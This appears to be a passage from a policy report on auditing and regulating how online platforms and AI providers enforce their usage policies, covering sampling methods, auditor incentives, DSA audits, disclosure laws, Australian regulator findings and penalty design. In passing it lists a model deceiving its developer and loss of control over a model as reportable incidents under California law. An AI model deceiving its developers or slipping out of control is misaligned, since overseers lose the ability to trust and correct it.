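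The Digital Services Act (DSA) will give researchers some rights. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers, including those at nonprofits, will be entitled to any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request further data to study risks to the public. These are rights to data, so they don't clearly protect someone who breaks the usage policy on purpose.

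### Estimating what the provider missed

An auditor with access to the provider's records can estimate its catch rate by looking for violations among the conversations that its systems did not flag. Suppose there were 10 million of these in a month. The auditor picks 10,000 at random, reads them and finds 12 violations. That is 0.12% of the sample, which implies about 12,000 missed violations in all. If the provider caught 3,000 violations in the same month, then

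catch rate = 3,000 / (3,000 + 12,000) = 20%

Another random sample might have contained 8 violations or 17. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, so the provider missed about 6,200 to 21,000 violations and caught roughly 13% to 33% of all violations. The estimate is imprecise, but it is precise enough to rule out a claim that the provider catches most violations.

An audit that finds no violations can be weak evidence that enforcement works. If an auditor reads 3,000 conversations that the provider did not flag and finds no violations, the true rate among unflagged conversations could still be 0.1%, because a sample of that size would miss violations at that rate about 5% of the time. Across 10 million unflagged conversations, a 0.1% rate means 10,000 missed violations. A provider that caught 3,000 violations could then have a catch rate of only 23%.

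A simple random sample also reveals very little about large customers. If they account for 100,000 of the 10 million conversations, only about 100 of the 10,000 sampled conversations will be theirs. The auditor can address this with stratified sampling, dividing the records into groups and sampling each one separately. For example, the auditor could read an extra 5,000 conversations from large customers. If 25 of those contain violations, the provider missed about 500 in this group. If it caught only 20, its catch rate for large customers is about 4%, with a range of roughly 3% to 6%, compared with 20% across all customers.

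Adding the two samples together would give 37 violations in 15,000 conversations, or 0.25%. That is about twice the true overall estimate, because the combined sample contains far too many large customers. Dividing the records into too many groups is also a problem because some become too small to interpret, as *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) notes in its discussion of stratified samples for auditing online platforms.

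Reviewers may also disagree about what breaks a rule. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people classify every item, that auditors measure how often they agree, and that a team of experts settle the disputes. Raw agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each find 12 violations in the sample of 10,000 but agree on only 6 of them. They agree about 99.9% of all the conversations, because nearly all are obviously innocent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of whose judgement to count changes the result a great deal:

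| What counts as a violation | Found in the sample | Estimated missed violations | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say so | 6 | 6,000 | 33% |
| One particular reviewer says so | 12 | 12,000 | 20% |
| Either reviewer says so | 18 | 18,000 | 14% |

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate too. A reviewer who wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations will report about 10 violations in a sample of 10,000 that contains none. If an auditor reports 12 violations from a sample that size without a second review, most of them may be mistakes.

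Some platforms already take samples like these. In the first round of risk reports under the DSA, Sekwenz and colleagues found that Snapchat described daily random samples with a 5% margin of error, while YouTube estimated undetected violations without giving its sample size. Snapchat's reporting was the best they found, but an auditor should ask whether the 5% means five percentage points, which would be too wide to measure a violation rate of 0.12%.

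Privacy is a serious objection to this method, since all but a few of the 10,000 conversations belong to people who did nothing wrong. The auditor can reduce the intrusion by working on the provider's own computers, removing names, keeping no copies and reporting only totals. Reading less of each conversation would protect users further but make the reviews less accurate. Sekwenz and colleagues, for example, describe a post that says "yes, let's do that", which looks harmless until the reader sees the antisemitic statements it answers.

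Customers with zero data retention leave no conversations for the auditor to sample. The provider could run a more thorough classifier on a random share of their traffic as it passes through and keep only the counts, but nobody could then check the classifier's decisions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A sound method doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to misreport the results. The best evidence on that problem comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the results to the regulator.

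Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a lenient auditor could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it cost to take all the required measurements, which suggests that auditors often skipped some.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system, with four changes:

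- Researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

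Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below that limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, and the pollution levels they reported were 50–70% higher. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

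The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think that plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year.

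They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. A smoke reading depends little on who takes it, but two honest reviewers can disagree about a conversation. If an AI auditor's pay depended on matching a second reviewer, the auditor might learn to guess what that reviewer would say. Back-checks would also need a different design, because a random 20% of the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example would include only two or three of the 12 violations. The second team should instead re-examine every conversation that the auditor marked as a violation and a random share of the rest.

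### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA makes companies pay for their own audits, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year "at their own expense". Under the detailed audit rules on EUR-Lex, each company contracts its own auditors, who must meet conditions on independence and expertise.

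Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 of the first DSA audit reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. Most opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to the public were positive, sometimes with comments. The auditors had mainly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, and rarely judged whether it had found the right risks or done enough about them.

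Auditors also declined to give an opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the European Commission was investigating. The auditors' industry group had recommended this approach, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that an auditor had not seen. Holznagel (2025) replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty for that reason. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, even though it said Meta had cooperated fully. Those provisions included the duties to assess and reduce risks, and the Commission has now provisionally found that Meta breached these duties over scam ads.

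X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It gave negative opinions on parts of X's risk management despite an open Commission investigation, and noted that X never produced the separate assessment of data-use risks it claimed to have. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. A company can thus replace its auditor after a bad report, though changing auditors isn't improper in itself and other EU laws require it periodically. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) describes the general danger of "audit capture", in which auditors depend on the companies they examine and may give biased results.

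A company that pays for its own audit can still get a bad report. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Two bad reports in a row evidently didn't worry Pornhub enough to change its position, whereas in Gujarat honest reports reduced pollution because plants expected penalties.

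Audits are also weaker because companies can help set the standard by which auditors judge them. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY relied on Meta's definitions where the law was vague. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final audit rules dropped any suggestion that auditors should replace a company's criteria with their own, although auditors may comment on the company's criteria. Holznagel argues that auditors must still interpret the law, since their job is to assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it.

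The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Holznagel reports that Meta defines this on Facebook as seven or more violations in a year, and that the penalty is a 24-hour regional block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but found no instance in which EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

The auditors did little testing of their own, according to Holznagel. EY, for instance, described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. Under an earlier German law, by contrast, evaluators sent platforms a substantial number of reports and watched what happened. Solarova and colleagues examined the audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and found that the auditors used methods designed for financial accounts, which change less than a platform's algorithms do. They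 recommend using simulated users to test how a platform behaves. Company documents can't replace such tests. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

### Products left out and searches cleaned up

An auditor who carefully examines a company's risk report can still miss a product that the report leaves out. X's annual reports did not assess Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its site. X offers Grok in several forms and another company developed it, but Vergnolle concluded that the law required X to assess it, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One of X's reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", because X considered its controls adequate.

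The DSA requires a separate risk assessment before a company introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission will examine whether X completed such an assessment and sent it to regulators before adding Grok's features. Auditors might have raised the question earlier, but Albert found that in the first round of audits, at least three auditors only advised companies to write clearer policies on when to do these assessments. They did not say whether any particular feature had needed one.

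X acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, the report mostly treats them as images that people make elsewhere and bring to X. This emphasis is strange because Grok had already posted millions of sexualised images on X itself.

To avoid this problem, an auditor of an AI provider should start by listing all the ways people can reach its models, including apps, cloud resellers and other companies' products. The auditor can then compare the number of requests the models answered with the number the audit covers. If the models answered 2 billion requests in a month and the audited products account for 1.2 billion, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 40%.

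Meta's treatment of its Ad Library made the library a poor measure of scam enforcement. Japanese regulators used the library, a public database of the ads on Meta's platforms, as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which reprints a Reuters investigation, describes how Meta improved its results. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

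Meta's documents described the aim as making the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 scam ads a week in these searches, and none on the last four days of the effort. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, and listed the search terms that regulators in each country might use.

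Stone, Meta's spokesman, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and that fewer of them in the library means fewer on the platform. Each deletion did remove a scam ad, but the regulators' searches stopped being a fair measure of how many remained. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 200, deleting those 200 reduces the total by 2%, but the same searches then find none.

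An AI provider that recognises a tester's accounts, or knows which requests a tester will use, can fix those cases and leave similar ones alone. Testers can make this harder by keeping some requests secret and changing them each time. Auditors with access to the full logs have a better defence, because they can draw their own random sample after a month has ended, when the provider can no longer improve its enforcement for that month.

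### Whether AI audits would cover usage policies

ChatGPT will be the first chatbot to face audits under the EU's Digital Services Act as a service in its own right. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These duties are especially relevant to under-enforcement. Sekwenz and colleagues explain that a company must consider how the enforcement of its own terms and conditions affects the risks it creates, and that auditors must check how it has assessed those risks.

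It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. The designation is based on its search function, which Vermeulen and Lemoine say has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think the ordinary chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided. OpenAI could therefore face the same dispute over scope that X did with Grok. The API for business customers seems even less likely to be included, so an auditor might never see the exceptions and reduced monitoring that large customers negotiate.

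AI-specific laws focus on what models can do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and generally calls for outside evaluators as well. Developers who follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

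These rules overlap with usage policies where misuse could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator may test whether a model will help with a cyberattack and whether its safeguards can stop someone who seeks that help. But the evaluator does not have to find out how many customers tried to use the model for a cyberattack last year, how many of them the provider banned, or whether it spared its most valuable customers. Ordinary fraud and harassment get even less attention, although they may account for much of the harm to outsiders. A model could pass every required evaluation while the provider knowingly left scammers' accounts open.

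Proposed methods for auditing platforms could fill part of this gap. Solarova and colleagues suggest simulated users, which would show whether a provider reacts to particular violations. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend random samples and double reviews, which are closer to what is needed to estimate the catch rate, but for a chatbot these require access to private conversations. To test for a commercial motive, the auditor would also need the provider's case files and revenue records.

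A law could require all of this and also adopt the Gujarat system, in which a regulator assigns the auditors and providers pay into a common fund. The DSA, the AI Act and California's law do not go that far.

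## Choosing what providers must disclose by law

Most laws on AI providers require information that the provider compiles itself, which costs less than an independent audit. Disclosure can still affect enforcement by raising L, the loss a provider bears if a violator stays. In the earlier example, L was $250 because someone traced one scam in four to the provider's model. If disclosure doubled that share, L would rise to $500 and the ban threshold would fall from 50% to 27%.

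### Four things a law can require

If the law requires a provider to publish its usage policy, customers and courts can hold the provider to it. A provider that ignores its published rules risks being accused of misleading people. But it can still hide everything about enforcement, including the exceptions it has granted to large customers, and it may respond to the requirement by dropping rules it doesn't intend to enforce.

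A duty to report enforcement figures lets outsiders follow a provider over time, but the provider can leave out the violations it missed. That omission can weaken the provider's incentive to look for violations. With the original numbers, a provider gains $150 by finding and banning a violator. If each recorded violation also costs it $60 in bad publicity, the gain falls to $90, and if the publicity costs more than $150, the provider is better off not looking. A law can counter this by also requiring an estimate of missed violations from a random sample, so that a provider that stopped looking would have to report a lower catch rate.

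A regulator with the power to question providers can ask for information that no standard form covers, such as the ban threshold, any revenue guardrail and the safeguards that managers rejected. The provider can answer narrowly, reply that it keeps no such figures, or challenge the request in court. Managers who expect these questions have an incentive to make decisions they could defend, but also to stop recording their reasons.

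In incident reports, providers tell the authorities about individual cases of serious harm, including some in which the victim never learned that an AI model was involved. The provider usually decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. If its duty to report begins only when it discovers an incident, it also has a reason not to investigate.

### What current laws require

No major law in the EU, California or New York requires a provider to show that it enforces its whole usage policy. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest. Article 14, reproduced by Prighter, requires companies to publish their restrictions and enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". A provider that ignored its own rules would arguably not be diligent, although the article also protects users from arbitrary bans.

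Article 15 requires companies to report at least once a year on the action they take on their own initiative, categorised by the type of illegal content or broken rule. The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the required figures. A company could base its error rate on successful appeals, which would again leave out the violations it missed.

An AI provider's DSA report can amount to a report on its usage policy. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that all the moderation it did on its own initiative was based on its terms and conditions. But lawmakers wrote the DSA for services that carry, store or help people find other people's content, and a chatbot's own answers don't fit that description neatly. Anthropic says the official form isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai. Neither company's report lists its API, so the figures may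 miss the business customers most likely to have negotiated exceptions.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine will add to OpenAI's duties in January 2027. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, more than four times the 45 million needed for designation. OpenAI will have to publish a repository of the ads it shows, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out. It won't have to send each moderation decision about search to the EU's public database, because that duty covers online platforms, not search engines.

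Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the documentation they prepare for companies that build on the model and, on request, for the AI Office. Many openly released models are exempt. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, but Klyman notes that the Act doesn't require developers to enforce these policies.

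Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, including deaths that an AI system contributed to. The Act defines an incident partly in terms of malfunction, so it is unclear whether the definition covers criminal misuse of a model that is working as intended.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish the general restrictions on a new model's use when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. That duty to comply does not cover the usage policy.

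Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Most violations of a usage policy would not qualify, even deadly ones. One kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The killings in Tumbler Ridge would not have met that definition. The other kinds involve stolen or altered model weights, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer.

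Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to SB 53. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, though, it focuses on catastrophic risks.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Since January 2026, operators have had to publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals may have noticed nearly every user in danger or missed most of them.

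| Law | Main duties relevant to usage policies | Must the provider show that it enforces its policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Publish the rules, enforce them diligently and report actions taken, for the services the law covers | Partly, through counts of actions |
| EU AI Act | Include the policy in technical documentation; report serious incidents involving the most capable models | No |
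| California SB 53 | Publish general restrictions on use; report critical safety incidents | No |
| California SB 243 | Publish a suicide-prevention protocol; report crisis referrals | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | No |

A government can require enforcement as well as disclosure. Klyman describes Chinese rules, adopted in July 2023, that require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, by warning them, limiting functions or suspending service. But Chinese guidance issued in 2024 also requires developers to prohibit content that subverts state power, so stricter enforcement there can mean more censorship.

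### What Australia's questions revealed

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has asked AI companies detailed questions about enforcement. In October 2025 it sent legally binding notices to four companion services, asking how they had protected children between July and September of that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarises their answers. Its figures for staff and reports are worldwide.

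| Service | Trust and safety staff | Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation material | Relevant models whose outputs the service checked for new material of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 1,527 | All |
| Chai | 6.5 | 8 | Two-thirds |
| Chub AI | 0 | 47 | None |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | Half |

Nomi's total of only two reports isn't very reassuring, given how little it checked. Character.AI is a much larger service, so its 1,527 reports don't show that it had a worse problem.

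The answers also showed how the companies treated people who broke the rules. Nomi gave a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inadequate, to users who repeatedly tried to obtain child sexual exploitation material. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new material of this kind in the chatbot's replies, but took no action when it detected references to such material only in their requests. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported the material to the authorities. Chai took no action against users it found to be below its minimum age.

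If a law requires companies to report only violations of their own terms, those with fewer rules look better. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so it had no violations of either kind to report. Character.AI, which had rules on both, confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography and 642 about self-harm.

Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. Yet when Australians searched for some companions, it told them that the law restricted some content in their country and added, "Please use a VPN". A VPN can disguise a user's location, so Chub AI was telling users how to get around its own block.

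The weakest answers concerned accuracy. eSafety asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods didn't produce a simple error rate but included testing for prevalence and measuring recall (the catch rate). eSafety's published summary doesn't include those results. Since Character.AI says it takes these measurements, a future notice could require it to report the numbers.

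The notices covered systems, staff and procedures but not revenue, so they could expose weak enforcement without showing that money was the cause. Nomi had only seven employees, so a lack of resources could explain its gaps at least as plausibly. eSafety didn't run technical tests to verify the answers. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that companies' policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work. She called for regulators to have the power to examine AI systems themselves.

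This round did not include the largest chatbots. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a set of internal briefings, explains that the regulator usually limits a round to four companies because a larger group delays publication. eSafety had previously questioned X about Grok's safeguards against pro-terrorist material, but X challenged the notice and a tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety. In April 2026, eSafety sent its next notices of this kind to four gaming companies.

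### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

All four companion services made changes around the time of the inquiry. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, when eSafety was already in contact with it. According to eSafety's announcement, Character.AI had introduced age checks for Australians and closed its chat function to those under 18 by the time the report was published. By then, Chai had also stopped offering free chats in Australia, and Nomi had added an instruction for its companions to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm.

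Disclosure doesn't fully explain these changes. Enforceable Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Chai's statement about free access described the situation on 8 March, the day before. Character.AI also faced American lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors. Chub AI's withdrawal protected users in Australia but not elsewhere.

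Asking the same questions repeatedly has produced mixed results. In 2024 eSafety ordered eight large services or their owners, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and sexual extortion. eSafety's second report found that Microsoft had expanded hash-matching in Outlook and OneDrive and that Discord had begun checking videos for known abuse, but eSafety said the companies were still failing to close critical gaps. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) reported in July that many platforms had declined to address serious gaps in their use of available technology, such as software that can recognise extortionists' scripts. There is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

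The Australian expectations behind these questions aren't enforceable. A company can be fined up to A$825,000 for failing to answer properly, but not for giving an honest answer that reveals poor safeguards. Even the duty to answer has been hard to enforce. X refused to pay a A$610,500 penalty over a 2023 notice and lost two court challenges. In April 2026, eSafety was still pursuing the company in a case filed more than two years earlier. Telegram answered another notice 160 days late and didn't pay its A$957,780 penalty. Parliament has since gone beyond disclosure. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that a new law makes online services, including AI chatbots, responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material.

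A company can also comply with a reporting law in a way that makes the figures meaningless. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to publish the number of complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 1,704, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special form that users had trouble finding, not those made through its ordinary reporting button.

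Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for a report that gave a distorted picture of the complaints it had received. Facebook maintained that its report complied with the law. An AI provider could also report a low figure by counting only complaints sent through a legal form and ignoring those made inside the chatbot, so a disclosure law should list every channel from which complaints must be counted.

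More detailed reporting doesn't guarantee accuracy. The DSA requires online platforms to send the Commission a record of each decision to restrict content, and the Commission publishes these records in a database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies. Part of the problem was that the database's structure didn't always suit what the platforms had to report.

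These errors are a bigger problem for comparing companies than for establishing that a company acted at all. Trujillo and colleagues could detect contradictions only because the companies had published the same information in separate reports, which shows the value of collecting it in two ways. A regulator of AI providers could similarly check published ban totals against a sample of account records.

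In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's advertising repository lacked important information, that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, and that its paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified. The first two failures made it harder for outsiders to check what was happening on the site. OpenAI will have similar duties on advertising and data access when the additional rules begin to apply to ChatGPT.

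The fine seems to have had some effect. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved X's compliance plan. The approval came two and a half years after the Commission opened its case, and it doesn't prove that X has carried out the plan. X is also asking the EU's courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Whatever the courts decide, a company that expects years of litigation has less reason to disclose damaging information promptly.

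### The free-speech objection in the United States

An American disclosure law must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year. The reports had to explain whether and how each company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. They also had to state how many posts the company had flagged and acted against in each category.

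X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the category reports were probably unconstitutional. People disagree intensely about what counts as hate speech or disinformation, so the court reasoned that making a company explain its definitions forced it to express a view on a controversial subject. The court therefore declined to apply the more lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, which lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. California settled in February 2025 and gave up the category reports, but companies still have to publish their terms.

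Supporters of disclosure can reply that a provider that reports closing 4,000 accounts for fraud is stating a fact, not taking a side in a political argument. This reply is much stronger for fraud or stolen cards, whose meaning is less disputed, than for hate speech. The court blocked the counts AB 587 required, along with the definitions, because a company can't count posts removed as hate speech without first deciding what hate speech is.

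Other rulings give the reply some support. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld a Texas law that required platforms to publish moderation figures, although the Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2024 without settling the disclosure question. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block a related law on reporting emissions. The order gave no reasons and applied only during the appeal, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with courts treating required measurements more leniently than required risk assessments.

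Companies continue to bring such challenges. In June 2025 X sued over New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires reports similar to California's. In December 2025 xAI made a compelled-speech argument against a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. An AI provider would probably also challenge a broad law requiring it to disclose enforcement figures.

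Suppose a state wants to know whether AI providers enforce their usage policies. It could require each provider to report how it defines misinformation and how many users it banned for it, but that closely resembles the part of AB 587 that failed. Requiring the number of accounts sanctioned under each of the provider's own rules would be safer, because the state wouldn't choose the categories. But a provider with a rule on hate speech could still object, and providers would have a reason to merge or delete rules.

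A law limited to conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse material, has a better chance in court. The state could define each category by reference to existing law, then require the provider to report how many accounts it caught, how long it took to act, and what it found in a random sample of the remaining accounts. The provider wouldn't have to explain its values or say whether its product is dangerous. Reviewers would still have to judge borderline cases in the sample, so a court might not regard the resulting estimate of missed violations as purely factual. The estimate would be easier to defend as a measurement if the provider also published its sampling method and the range of uncertainty.

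Keeping the reports confidential wouldn't be enough to save a broader law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't require companies to write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state, not the public. Requiring companies to hand over existing business records should be easier to defend than requiring them to write new opinions. A regulator could ask for the provider's ban threshold, its list of suspected violations or a memo about a cancelled safeguard without making the provider take a public position.

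The narrower law would miss under-enforcement of rules on lawful but harmful content, such as some political deception. A regulator could still test for commercial motives without anyone having to define misinformation. It could compare how a provider treats fraud by large customers with how it treats fraud by small ones, or compare its treatment of fraud against the public with its treatment of theft from the provider itself.

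## Setting penalties and liability high enough to matter

A provider that has to disclose weak enforcement may accept the embarrassment if better enforcement would cost more. Fines and lawsuits can change that, but only if they are both likely enough and large enough. The condition for deterrence is

chance of being held liable × penalty > gain from not enforcing

### How a penalty moves the ban threshold

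The original example, with $100 for R, $50 for F and $250 for L, gives a ban threshold of 50%. Suppose a new law creates a 1% chance that the provider must pay $10,000 for leaving a violator in place. The expected penalty of $100 raises L to $350, and the threshold becomes

(100 + 50) / (350 + 50) = 37.5%

The same law has no effect on an account worth $400, because the provider would still gain $50 by keeping it, even if certain of the violation.

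The public's preferred threshold for the $100 account was about 15%. To lower the provider's threshold to that level, the expected penalty has to equal the $700 of outside harm. At a 1% chance of liability, the penalty would have to be $70,000, a hundred times the harm. A court that only compensated the victim would award $700, which adds $7 to L and lowers the threshold from 50% to 49%. Ordinary compensation therefore does little about violations that victims can seldom trace, such as scams written with a chatbot.

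Delay also weakens a penalty. If the provider can earn 10% a year on its money, a $10,000 penalty due in five years is equivalent to paying about $6,200 today, so the threshold falls only to 41%.

A penalty can also be too high. If the provider expected to pay $10,000 for every violator it left in place, its threshold for banning an account would drop to about 1.5%, and it would ban many innocent people. A penalty lowers the threshold only if the provider can avoid paying it by banning the violator.

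### Fines against gains

Meta considered fines over scam ads certain and expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to an internal document described in the Reuters articles collected by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta's internal documents also show that higher-risk scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year, so the largest fine it expected equaled just over seven weeks of that revenue.

But Meta gains less from higher-risk ads than the revenue they bring in, because it resells the space when it removes an ad. If the replacement ads bring in 80% as much, removing all the higher-risk ads costs Meta $1.4 billion a year, and if they bring in 90% as much, it costs $0.7 billion. Even at the lower figure, Meta would gain more from two years of inaction than it would lose to a $1 billion fine. Enforcement also costs Meta money for staff and revenue from honest advertisers it blocks by mistake.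 Meta tells investors that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce its revenue and that the effect may become material.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows much larger fines, up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta projected that prohibited ads would bring in $16 billion, or 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, which implies total revenue of about $158 billion. The maximum fine would then be about $9.5 billion.

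An EU fine punishes conduct in the EU, so that figure should be compared with Meta's gain there rather than with the full $7 billion. Suppose a fifth of the higher-risk revenue, or $1.4 billion a year, comes from the EU. Over three years Meta would gain $4.2 billion if it couldn't replace any of the ads, and $840 million if replacements brought in 80% as much. For the expected fine to outweigh the gain, the chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed 44% in the first case but only 9% in the second.

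So the legal maximum is probably high enough if Meta believes the European Commission might impose something close to it. Meta seems not to have believed this, since its documents put expected penalties at about a tenth of the maximum. The Commission's preliminary finding of December 2026 may have changed that expectation, but Meta won't know the size of any fine until the Commission's final decision.

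The AI laws vary widely in what they allow:

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | $600 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $700 million |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
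| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
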